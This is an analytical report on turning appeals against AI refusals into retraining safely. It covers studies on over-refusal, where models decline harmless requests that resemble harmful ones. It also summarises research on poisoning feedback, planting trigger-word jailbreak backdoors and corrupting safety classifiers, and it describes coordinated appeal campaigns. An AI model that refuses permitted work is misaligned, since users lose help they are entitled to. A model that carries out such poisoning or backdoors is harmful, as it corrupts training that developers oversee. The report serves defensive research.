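In the example of a million refusals, reviewers reverse 4,975 in a month, and 475 of those reversals are false. Suppose 20 of the genuine reversals concern one family of pesticides, and a group files 2,000 appeals against correct refusals about those pesticides. Reviewers wrongly grant 5% of these appeals, which is their usual error rate.

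| | Pesticide questions | All subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reversals | 20 | 4,500 |
| False reversals without the campaign | 0 | 475 |
| False reversals with the campaign | 100 | 575 |
| False reversal rate without the campaign | 0% | 9.5% |
| False reversal rate with the campaign | 83% | 11.3% |

If the developer trains on reversals, 83% of its labels about these pesticides are now wrong, but the overall rate has risen by less than two percentage points. If the group had spread the same 100 false reversals evenly over 100 subjects, each subject would have gained only one. A developer therefore has to track appeals and reversals by subject, where a jump from a few dozen appeals to 2,000 is easy to see.

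The 5% error rate is an average, and organisers can look for requests that reviewers find harder to judge. If reviewers reversed 30% of the campaign's appeals, the campaign would produce 600 false reversals, and 97% of all reversals on the subject would be false.

Also training on rejected appeals would weaken this campaign, because its 1,900 failures would become examples in favour of refusing. But it would help a group that wants the system to refuse more. The group could file thousands of hopeless appeals about a subject and lose nearly all of them. Each label would be correct, but if the model couldn't tell the 20 genuine cases from the 1,900 others, it would learn to refuse the genuine ones too.

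### One user and a few hundred votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user with no special access could change a model through prompts and votes. The model wrote all the responses, and the user voted for the false ones. In the standard run, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples. The user supplied 200 of them, and the rest were ordinary feedback.

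In one test, the attacker tried to convince the model that an invented animal existed. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement, it chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led it to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

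The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. The model wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended tasks, but in the standard run it didn't repeat the invented facts or the false news. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers were false. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it something that contradicts its knowledge. If so, refusals may be an easier target than facts, since a model that refuses a question can often already answer it.

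The effect also depended on the training method. The main runs used a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. Under DPO, which trains on pairs of responses, the reported effect was only 11% on the two-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar result with DPO when 10% of the pairs were poisoned. The models learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to new prompts. This is mildly reassuring for a developer who turns reversals into preference pairs, though neither experiment tested refusals.

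### How much false data it takes

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who compares responses to harmful requests and marks the more harmful one as better whenever the prompt contains a secret trigger word. The experiment used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. With false labels on 0.5% of the data, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer response fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Changing the final chat model's behaviour required false labels on about 5% of the data, partly because the annotator couldn't label the responses the model produced during the last stage of training. When all the false labels concerned a single topic, 3% was enough, but the effect spread little to other topics.

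*FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on a code-completion system that learns from users' corrections. The researchers trained a model with 350 million parameters on five successive batches of data. Nine poisoned examples among the 85,082 in the last batch made the model suggest the attacker's code in 20.5% to 68.6% of attempts, depending on the attack. When the researchers poisoned the first batch at the same rate, the effect disappeared as the model trained on clean batches, but poisoning the last batch as well brought it back. When they poisoned 1% of the first batch, two of the three attacks still worked more than 90% of the time after four clean batches.

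Poisoning a large model may take no more false data than poisoning a small one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

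Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test closer to refusals, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the attack worked. They didn't test whether behaviour planted early in training would survive a company's usual safety training. In one experiment, further clean training slowly weakened the effect.

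Other results suggest that the share of false data matters more than the number of examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to give models a hidden liking for a person, country or religion. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Rando and Tramèr also thought the share mattered more. The experiments differ too much to settle the question, but the pesticide campaign would be a concern either way, since the subject has 100 false labels, which make up 83% of its reversals.

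### Damage that general tests miss

Poisoning can change one narrow behaviour and leave the rest of a model nearly unchanged. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and trained 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on the mixture. The poisoned examples trained the models to include a chosen name, place, animal or year in their creative writing. Eleven of the 12 did so in more than 70% of outputs under the settings that worked best on them, although the average over all settings was 39%. In other tasks, the chosen content appeared in about 0.5% of outputs, and scores on standard tests changed by about one percentage point. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant.

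Attackers can also make a system refuse more. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied a safety classifier that the developer keeps retraining on newly caught jailbreaks, as they say Anthropic does. They used Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. A separate model turns each jailbreak into several training examples, and the attackers manipulated that model into producing harmless text, which was then labeled "unsafe".

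With 1% of the training data poisoned, the classifier blocked an average of 78% of harmless questions in the five targeted subjects, compared with 4.7% in other subjects. The rate in the targeted subjects ranged from 47% for high school biology to 98% for professional law. A competitor or a political group might want this result. In another version of the attack, the classifier missed up to 96% of harmful requests when they included a theme the attackers had chosen.

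Poisoning 1% of the data took only 18 submitted jailbreaks, because the system turned each one into about three examples. A developer who generates variations on each refusal reversed on appeal to get more training data would also multiply the false reversals.

### What a reviewer changes

These attacks are worrying, but most are easier than poisoning a well-run appeals process. In the experiments, no person checked each example against a written policy before it entered training.

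| Study | What the attacker supplied | Checks before training |
|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | None |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | None |
| Sun, Du and colleagues | Unfinished code and "corrected" completions | Automatic quality rules |
| Souly and colleagues | Whole documents or conversations | None |
| Sun, Suri and colleagues | Requests and complete responses | None |
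| Huang and colleagues | Jailbreaks | A model confirmed that each was harmful |
| Draganov and colleagues | Complete responses | Automatic filters, including a model told about the attack |

In Hillel and colleagues' study, a user needed 200 votes to supply 200 poisoned examples. If the user had to file appeals instead, and reviewers granted 5% of bad appeals, it would take about 4,000 appeals. A second, blind review would raise the number to about 80,000 if the two reviewers made independent mistakes. But if the organisers of a coordinated campaign knew which requests were borderline and appealed only those, and each reviewer had a 50% chance of granting them, 800 appeals would get 200 false labels past both reviewers.

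Appellants also have less control over the training data than most of these attackers. They write the request and the argument, but the developer can write the helpful answer and leave the argument out. Doing so blocks the kind of attack that Draganov and colleagues used, which relied on poisoned responses. Their attack survived all 11 of the defences they tried on the data, including having one model paraphrase every response and having a model that knew exactly how the attack worked try to remove the poisoned examples.

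A reviewer who reads one case at a time can miss a pattern across many cases. Suppose a group appeals only against wrongful refusals, but every request shares some unusual feature. Each reversal is correct, yet the model may learn that the feature itself is a reason to answer. The developer can check for features that are much more common among reversals than in ordinary traffic, and add training examples that contain the feature but that the system should still refuse.

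Dishonest reviewers are a bigger danger than dishonest appellants, because a reviewer can create a false label with every decision. Rando and Tramèr studied an annotator in this position. A company can reduce the risk by assigning cases at random and requiring two reviewers to agree before it trains on a reversal, so that one person can't decide every appeal on a subject.

### Limits on influence

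The simplest defence is to cap how many appeals each person can contribute. If the company accepts one appeal per person per subject each month, 2,000 appeals about pesticides in one month require 2,000 accounts. With a cap of five, they require 400. An honest specialist who runs into the same block every day would reach either cap quickly. The company can rule on every appeal from that person and limit only how many become training labels, but then the cap no longer limits how many times an attacker can try.

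A cap on each subject limits the damage without making the labels more accurate. If the developer draws 20 of the 120 pesticide reversals at random, about 83% of them, or 17, will still be false. The developer can make better use of the cap by investigating any subject that exceeds it. Reviewing all 120 cases blind would take little work. If reviewers' errors are independent, about 5 of the 100 false reversals and 18 of the 20 genuine ones would remain, and the false reversal rate would fall from 83% to 22%. The rate wouldn't fall at all if reviewers shared the same mistaken reading of the policy, so someone also has to check the rule they are applying.

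The developer can also limit the influence of dishonest sources by how it combines them, for example by taking the median. Suppose five groups of reviewers estimate the share of pesticide refusals that are wrongful, and their estimates are 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 90%. The average is 20%, but the median is 3%. One or two dishonest groups can't move the median outside the range of the honest estimates, but three can. The method works for reviewers because the developer controls how many there are, but not for appellants in a narrow subject, where 2,000 organised accounts would outnumber a few dozen honest users.

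Training methods designed to tolerate false data have the same weakness if they assume only a limit on its overall share. A method that tolerates 5% false data would give little protection in the one subject where the campaign's 100 labels make up most of the data, even though they are only 2% of all reversals.

Automatic detection is even less dependable. Sun, Du and colleagues tried three methods for finding poisoned feedback. The most sensitive method caught at most 55% of the poisoned content, and it discarded 46% of the feedback when none of it was poisoned. Huang and colleagues had better results with a model that screened jailbreaks before they entered the pipeline. The model missed about 10% of the poisoned jailbreaks and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones, but Huang and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a screen could evade it more often.

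### Planted appeals, delays and identity checks

To measure how often reviewers make mistakes, the company can mix real appeals with test appeals, which are invented or old cases with a known right answer. It can also focus these tests on a subject that a campaign is targeting. If it plants 200 appeals against correct pesticide refusals, reviewers with a 5% error rate should reverse about 10. If they reverse 60, the campaign's arguments are probably persuading them, or the rule is unclear. A reviewer who does much worse than colleagues on the same kind of case may be careless or dishonest.

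The planted cases have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will recognise them and take more care with them. They also have to resemble the appeals in the current campaign, so the company needs new ones whenever the organisers change tactics. They test only cases where the answer is known, so they can't show how reviewers should decide a request that the policy doesn't clearly cover.

Delaying the training gives the company time to notice a campaign. If it trains on reversals a month after reviewers decide them, it can look for clusters of similar appeals and remove their labels before they affect the model. Attackers also have to wait longer to see what worked. In the meantime, the system keeps making the mistakes that honest users have reported. Delay is a bigger problem with new jailbreaks, where the point of retraining a classifier is to respond quickly. Huang and colleagues argue that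 a system can't have fast adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to poisoned data all at once.

Caps on individuals work only as well as the company can tell people apart. Sun, Du and colleagues estimate that about ten malicious accounts could supply 0.01% of the feedback in a system with 100,000 contributing users, if each account contributed as much as an ordinary user. That was enough poisoned data for their attacks on the small code model. Charging for accounts makes an attack somewhat more expensive, but attackers can sell the accounts afterwards.

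One suggested defense is to use feedback from verified users as a clean reference and look for other feedback that differs from it. Attackers could still buy or borrow verified accounts, though needing them would make a campaign harder. The larger problem for appeals is that honest unverified users differ from verified ones too. If most verified users are security professionals, a hospice nurse's appeals will look unusual. The company can give unusual appeals an extra review, but it shouldn't discard them automatically.

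### The price of making honesty pay

The defences described so far are meant to catch false feedback or limit its effect. Another approach is to design the training so that nobody has a reason to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a setting in which several people compare responses and each wants the final model to suit their own preferences. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

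Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example of how a person can benefit from lying. Policy A is worth 0.5 to each of two people. Policy B is worth 0.75 to the first person and nothing to the second. A method that maximises the total benefit chooses A, with a total of 1 against 0.75 for B. If the first person pretends that A is worth nothing to them, the reported totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and the method chooses B. The first person gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5. They also prove that, in the worst case, one strategic person can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

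A strategyproof method, which removes any incentive to lie, does at least *k* times worse than the best policy in the worst case when there are *k* people. With 10 people, it can't guarantee more than a tenth of the possible benefit, however much data they supply. The proof relies on a theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. In both cases, people have no reason to lie because the method ignores most of what they want.

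Leaving people a small incentive to lie reduces the policy's quality much less than removing the incentive entirely. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating how much each person values each feature of a response, taking the median for each feature, and choosing a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. The most that anyone can gain by lying is then roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons each person makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. As both the number of people and the number of comparisons grow, the chosen policy approaches the best one.

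These guarantees hold only if people's preferences are weighted sums of known features, the comparisons cover a wide range of possible policies, and the developer can adjust each feature independently. Most appellants file only one or two appeals, so the limit on what they could gain by lying would be too loose to be useful. The limit makes more sense for regular reviewers who decide thousands of cases.

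Kleine Buening and colleagues also have a different goal. They want to satisfy the people who give feedback, and they assume that those people represent everyone the model should serve. Nearly all appellants want an answer, and they don't include the people a wrongful answer would harm. A company can avoid much of this problem by treating an appeal as a claim to check against the policy and giving no weight to the appellant's preference. It would then need a method like the median only when people disagree about values.

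### What an appeal reveals about the boundary

A failed appeal can still help an attacker. If someone could arrange 1,000 versions of a request from harmless to harmful, and the company's decisions were consistent, ten decisions would be enough to find where refusals begin, because each would halve the remaining range. Attackers can already do this with ordinary requests. Appeals also let them find requests that reviewers treat more leniently than the classifier does, which they could then use in a campaign.

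People who appeal learn more when the company gives reasons. If it tells the hospice nurse about the exception for a professional purpose, she knows what to explain, but someone planning a poisoning could use the same information to make a false claim. If the company gives her no reasons, she can't point out a mistake or find out whether proof of her registration would help.

How much the stated reason for a refusal helps people get around it depends on the rule. If the policy allows questions about the safe storage of pesticides, publishing that rule does little harm, because the company can tell from the request whether it concerns storage. If a user can satisfy the rule with a statement nobody can check, publishing the rule makes that statement less useful as evidence. A company can therefore be more open about rules that depend on the request itself or on proof of identity. For other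 refusals, it can name the rule but leave out the classifier's score and the words that triggered the refusal. A wide safety margin, which limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, also makes openness less risky.

### Hidden and visible safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it went beyond withholding reasons and hid some of the safeguards themselves. It disclosed in the system card that the model would quietly give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Goldman reported that users would get no notice, unlike with the restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and argued that the approach avoided helping the actors most willing to break its terms.

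Many AI researchers were angry, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. They mainly objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. A day after the release, Anthropic said it would make these safeguards visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

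Visible safeguards may block more harmless requests because they are easier to evade. Someone trying to get past a classifier can learn from a notice that it has caught them, then reword the request and try again. If the safeguard is hidden, they may accept a poor answer without realising that it is deliberately poor. To get the same protection from a visible safeguard, the company may have to block a wider range of requests, including more from honest users.

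But an honest user can't appeal against a refusal they don't know about. If the hidden safeguard weakens an answer by mistake, the user may blame the model, or rely on the answer and make a mistake. At 0.03% of traffic, 100 million requests would include about 30,000 weakened answers, and only an audit would find the mistaken ones. Secrecy would also make people less sure of the model's other answers, since any poor answer might be deliberate.

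Visible refusals are the better choice for a company that wants to learn from appeals, even if they mean more false positives at first, because users can report those mistakes and reviewers can correct them. The company can discourage probing in other ways, such as charging for some blocked requests, as Anthropic does for those involving frontier model development.

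## From decided appeals to a changed refusal policy

After a company decides an appeal and checks the decision, it still has to choose what to change. Eder and colleagues suggest that social media platforms use patterns in dispute decisions to clarify their policies, adjust automated thresholds and train moderators. An AI company can also retrain the model that refused.

Anthropic's biology update and the over-refusal experiments below are directly about refusals, but the evidence on learning from past decisions comes from refund claims and social media posts.

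### Six places to make a correction

The table lists the places where a decided appeal can act, starting with the easiest to inspect.

| Place | How far one wrong label spreads | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | To every request the rule covers, but only after someone rewrites the rule | Restore the old text |
| Store of past decisions | Mostly to near-copies of the case | Correct or delete the entry |
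| Classifier examples | To requests the classifier treats as similar | Remove the example and retrain, or restore the old classifier |
| Decision threshold | To every request that scores between the old and new thresholds | Restore the old number |
| Reward model | To whatever the main model learns from its scores | Restore or retrain both models |
| Direct reward for the deployed model | Potentially to refusals on any subject | Restore an older model and lose its later improvements |

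Changing a written rule has an immediate effect only if the system reads the policy each time it makes a decision. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier built to do this. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on Bluesky posts. When detailed rules and exceptions were added to short definitions of each kind of harm, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and agreed more closely with human annotators. Clearer rules can therefore prevent many mistaken blocks without retraining.

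But some classifiers don't follow the policy they are given. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, had an F1 score of 0.14 on random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Supplying the full policy did not close the gap.

Exceptions also make a policy harder to apply. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 35.3% when some rules depended on others, and to 12.9% when the policy was rewritten in invented terms. Listing every broken rule is harder than deciding whether to refuse, but a company that adds an exception after each successful appeal may end up with a policy its models can't apply.

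### Learning from past decisions

The company can store the decided case and show it to the system when a similar request arrives, instead of adding an exception to its refusal policy. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares the system to a lawyer who knows what the words of a statute mean but reads earlier cases to see how courts have applied them.

The evidence on whether past cases work better than rules is mixed. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, found that past decisions led to more accurate judgments than written rules in four of five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models. On Bluesky, Majumdar and colleagues found almost no difference, with F1 scores of 0.59 for examples and 0.60 for rules. With examples, frontier models took about three times as long to run and cost about three times as much. Past cases may help most where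 a community has never written its standards down in detail.

A stored decision can be wrong, and Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, measured how much past decisions affect new ones. They gave models a refund or insurance policy, a borderline request and three past cases. When the past cases were near-copies of the request, changing all three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 30 to 55 points. For one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the increase was 43 points with near-copies of the request but only 9 with near-copies of a different request under the same policy. A wrong stored decision therefore does the most harm when a new request is very similar to the original.

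The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the recorded decisions removed, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, possibly because a borderline request looks weak beside stronger ones. If refusals work the same way, a store full of reversed refusals of obviously harmless requests could make the system stricter with the next borderline request.

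Yao and colleagues also tried having a model decide each past case again before showing it. To test this, they flipped a quarter of the stored decisions, choosing the cases that the search was most likely to retrieve. These errors shifted DeepSeek's decisions by 40 points without the check and by 5 to 10 points with it. However, the checking model made errors of its own, and the improvement fell short of the researchers' 70% goal on the measure they had chosen in advance.

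### Changes inside the system

A new classifier example is harder to inspect than a stored decision because nobody can list in advance which requests the classifier will treat as similar to it. But the example affects only the filter, and the developer can restore the previous classifier.

Thresholds are easy to change, but changing one can't correct a single case without affecting others. Suppose the system refuses requests that score above 0.5, and a reviewer reverses a refusal that scored 0.7. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.7, the system will also answer every other request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

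A wrong label in the reward model's training data affects users only through further training of the main model, which may dilute its effect. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, changing the main model's behavior took about ten times as many false labels as corrupting the reward model. But once the main model has learned from bad scores, repairing the reward model alone doesn't correct it.

The riskiest option is to reward the deployed model directly for answering whenever an appeal succeeds. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, training small models to stop refusing prompts in one category.

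| Mistral-7B, share of prompts refused | Before | After training on "safety" prompts | With refusals from other categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94% | 37% | 41% |
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 10% | 70% |
| Bias | 97% | 40% | 57% |
| Harmless prompts | 42% | 35% | 38% |

Most of the cybersecurity refusals disappeared, although nobody had targeted them, and the model still refused most of the harmless prompts it had refused before. Adding examples of refusals from the other categories restored the cybersecurity refusals but not all of the bias refusals. The original method, like training on reversals alone, only discouraged refusing, without giving the model examples where refusing was right.

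*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a related pattern in models trained to give bad advice. The bad behaviour carried over to new subjects much more easily than to new kinds of task. Deciding whether to refuse is the same task in every subject, which may be why changes to how a model makes that decision spread so widely.

### The August 2026 biology update

Anthropic started with the written rules when it reduced Fable 5's biology blocks. It says its staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and describing the harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, created new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research, meaning work that could serve good or harmful ends. These changes reduced biology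 fallbacks by about 85%.

This order has a big advantage over training on complaints. A user's misleading report can affect the classifier only if it leads someone to change a rule, and other people can read and question that change. A bad rule would still do more harm than a bad example, because the company would generate many examples from it.

Anthropic doesn't say whether user reports led to any of the new rules. It reports an 85% reduction in biology fallbacks, but not how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. If 20 of every 1,000 fallbacks before the update involved harmful requests, the 850 removed could include all 20 or none of them. Anthropic says the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content, which suggests that most harmful requests remain blocked.

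Anthropic has a clearer process for reports that a model helped when it should have refused. After the Amazon bypass, it proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. It opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks, and promised to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe ones as soon as it confirmed them. US government testers examined the old and new cyber safeguards. Anthropic has announced no comparable scoring system or deadline for reports of wrongful refusals.

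### Why corrections spread too far

Research on over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests that look harmful, helps explain why one correction affects so many others. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts of harmful requests. One of their training examples asks how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents. With the harmful intent removed, it asks how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. A version of Llama 3 refused under 4% of these harmless versions before it was trained only to refuse harmful requests, and all of them afterward. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%.

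Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, express the same idea mathematically. Training a model to give response *y* to prompt *x* changes the probability of that response to another prompt *x*′ by an amount roughly proportional to their similarity:

Δ*P*(*y* | *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*).

*K* is large when the two prompts would push the model's weights in similar directions. Lu and colleagues found that *K* was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, and that ordinary safety training barely changed it. Training a model to refuse harmful prompts therefore makes it more likely to refuse similar harmless ones. Likewise, a reversal that teaches the model to answer a harmless request should make it more likely to answer a harmful one with similar wording.

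A model can still learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, even when the training data correctly labels them as requests to answer. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that harmful examples push the weights in a few shared directions, so their effects add up. Those changes also make the model more likely to refuse the harmless lookalikes.

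All three groups tested remedies on small models.

- Xue and colleagues trained on 248 harmless examples built from the harmful ones, instead of about 22,000 general examples.
- Lu and colleagues added a stage before safety training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and their lookalikes.
- Chen and colleagues removed the shared refusal directions from the updates for harmless lookalikes. If **g** is the update and **P** projects it onto those directions, training uses **g** − **Pg**. They also separated the internal representations.

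| Study and model | Harmless lookalikes refused | Harmful requests that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, Llama 3 | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama 3 | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama 2 | 34% → 23% | 4% → 4% |

Each row compares ordinary training with the remedy. The studies used different tests, so the rows don't show which remedy is best. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, which is cruder than having someone judge the answers. Still, in two of the three studies, making the model more helpful also let more harmful requests through. An increase from 1.4% to 8.0% might be acceptable for questions about filing cabinets, but not for questions about pathogens.

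Adding harmless examples without changing anything else gave mixed results. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 still refused 41% of the lookalikes in the table. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training with 100 lookalikes among 500 examples cut refusals from 74% to 34%, although some of those examples came from the same collection as the test. How well an example works seems to depend on how closely it matches the requests that the developer wants the model to stop refusing.

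Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, looked instead at how a model reasons before it answers. They rewarded a small model for exploring harmful interpretations of harmful prompts in its reasoning, and separately for giving a safe final answer. The model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.892 for a model rewarded only for the outcome. When the researchers applied both rewards to the whole response instead of to each part separately, harmful reasoning spread to ordinary requests and the answers became less helpful. An appeal's outcome is also a single verdict on a whole response, so it can't show which part of the model's reasoning went wrong.

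### Pairing each reversal with a refusal

A model that answers more harmless requests may have become more permissive overall. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie et al., 2025) compared four models on safe prompts and on unsafe prompts, some of which were slightly edited versions of the safe ones. For example, one edit turned "How to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?" into a question about strangling a person. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts, the fewest of the four, but it also had the lowest refusal rate on the unsafe ones, at 81%. Qwen2-VL refused the most of both kinds.

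A developer can build the same contrast into training by pairing each reversed case with a similar request that the system should still refuse. Training on reversals alone favours answering everything, but if each reversal has one partner, answering is preferred in half of the comparisons. The best overall score difference under the preference formula is then ln(1/1) = 0, so the model can't improve by becoming more permissive or more cautious in general, only by learning what distinguishes the two requests in each pair.

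The partner has to differ in the feature that matters under the policy. A question about storing a pesticide safely could be paired with one about slipping it into someone's food. For the hospice nurse's question about a fatal dose, the wording can stay the same while the asker changes. A verified health worker should get the clinical answer, and anyone else should get general safety advice.

Reviewers should check the partners as carefully as the reversals. If one model writes all the partners, the system may learn to recognise that model's style instead of the harmful intent. The one-to-one ratio is also artificial, since 95% of the million refusals in the example were correct. A classifier trained on equal numbers will underestimate how often refusing is right unless the developer adjusts its scores or threshold.

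### A procedure from appeal to release

The following procedure is a synthesis of these findings and the earlier safeguards. It doesn't describe any company's existing system.

1. **Record.** When a user appeals, save the full record of the refusal, and add the reviewer's reasons later.
2. **Merge duplicates.** Treat repeated appeals and identical requests from different users as one case.
3. **Sort by cause.** Keep the cases where the reviewer found the refusal wrong on the original record. Handle new evidence, policy changes and goodwill separately, and send every case on a subject with catastrophic risks to the people responsible for that policy.
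4. **Re-review blind.** Have a second reviewer judge the original request blind.
5. **Cap influence.** Limit how much any person, organisation or subject can contribute to training.
6. **Pair.** Match each remaining case with a similar request that the system should still refuse.
7. **Add audit samples.** Include randomly chosen refusals and answers.
8. **Train.** Rewrite the rule first if the cases show that it is unclear, then retrain the classifier on examples that follow the rule. Change the main model only if the main model was what refused. Keep some cases out of training for testing.
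9. **Test both errors.** Measure wrongful refusals and wrongful answers on the held-out cases, including cases on subjects that the update wasn't meant to affect.
10. **Release in stages.** Run the new version in the background first, then give it to a small group of users and expand from there.
11. **Roll back if needed.** Restore the previous version if either error passes a limit set before the release.

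### What survives each step

In the example of a million refusals, reviewers made 4,500 correct reversals and 475 mistaken ones. Suppose they also grant 1,000 appeals against correct refusals because of new evidence, changed rules or goodwill. One reversal in five repeats another case, a quarter of the remaining cases involve catastrophic risks, and the caps exclude a tenth of the cases that pass blind re-review. The company also audits 20,000 refusals on other subjects, of which 5% are wrongful, and trains only on those that two reviewers both judge to be mistakes.

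| After this step | Refusal was wrong | Refusal was correct | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals granted | 4,500 | 1,475 | 24.7% |
| Duplicates merged | 3,600 | 1,180 | 24.7% |
| Other causes removed | 3,600 | 380 | 9.5% |
| Catastrophic subjects set aside | 2,700 | 285 | 9.5% |
| Blind re-review | 2,430 | 14 | 0.6% |
| Influence capped | 2,187 | 13 | 0.6% |
| Audit cases added | 2,997 | 60 | 2.0% |
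| A fifth held out for testing | 2,398 | 48 | 2.0% |

Adding a partner for each case gives the developer about 4,900 training examples. Before the audit, the procedure discards just over half of the genuine reversals and more than 99% of the false ones.

The audit raises the false share because wrongful refusals are much rarer in a random sample than among appeals. It is still worth including because about nine in ten of the mistakes it finds were never appealed.

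These figures assume that reviewers make independent mistakes. If they tend to misjudge the same borderline requests, and a tenth of correct refusals are borderline as in the earlier example, blind re-review leaves about 140 false reversals instead of 14. The audit adds about 475 more, and roughly 16% of the final corrections are false. A company whose reviewers often disagree should therefore clarify the rule before it trains on their decisions.

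### Testing both errors

An update should go ahead only if the mistakes it fixes outweigh those it creates. Let *a* be the share of wrongful refusals that the update corrects and *b* the share of correct refusals that it turns into wrongful answers. If *c* is the damage from a wrongful refusal and *H* the damage from a wrongful answer, the update reduces total damage in the example when

50,000 × *a* × *c* > 950,000 × *b* × *H*, or equivalently *b* < (*a*/19) × (*c*/*H*).

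To show that *b* is below a limit, the developer can test the system on requests it should refuse. If the system answers none of *n* such requests, *b* is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The table assumes that the update corrects 20% of wrongful refusals.

| Damage from a wrongful answer, relative to a wrongful refusal | Highest acceptable *b* | Test requests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
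| Equal | 1.05% | 285 |
| 10 times | 0.105% | 2,850 |
| 1,000 times | 0.00105% | 285,000 |

These tests should include the partners of reversed cases, known jailbreaks, and requests in which the user objects or claims a profession. Mushtaq and colleagues' results show why the tests should also cover subjects outside the update.

Running the new classifier in the background, where it scores live requests but doesn't affect the response, makes wrongful answers much easier to find. Suppose it would correct 10,000 wrongful refusals a month and create 950 wrongful answers. Reviewers only need to look at the 10,950 requests that the old version refused and the new one would answer, rather than search for the 950 among 100 million answers. A random sample of 1,000 of these requests would contain about 87 wrongful answers, which the developer can correct before any user receives one. The developer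 can make the same comparison for a retrained model, but it takes more compute because both versions have to write a response.

### Undoing a release

Before releasing an update, the company should decide what would trigger a rollback, because people who have worked on the update for weeks will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Complaints and thumbs-down clicks can't be the only trigger, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed, so reviewers need to keep sampling the new version's answers.

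Releasing a refusal change separately from other changes also makes it easier to roll back. If the company bundles it with better coding and a new memory feature, rolling back means losing those too, so managers will hesitate. Each training example should include the number of the appeal it came from, so that the company can remove a bad batch and retrain.

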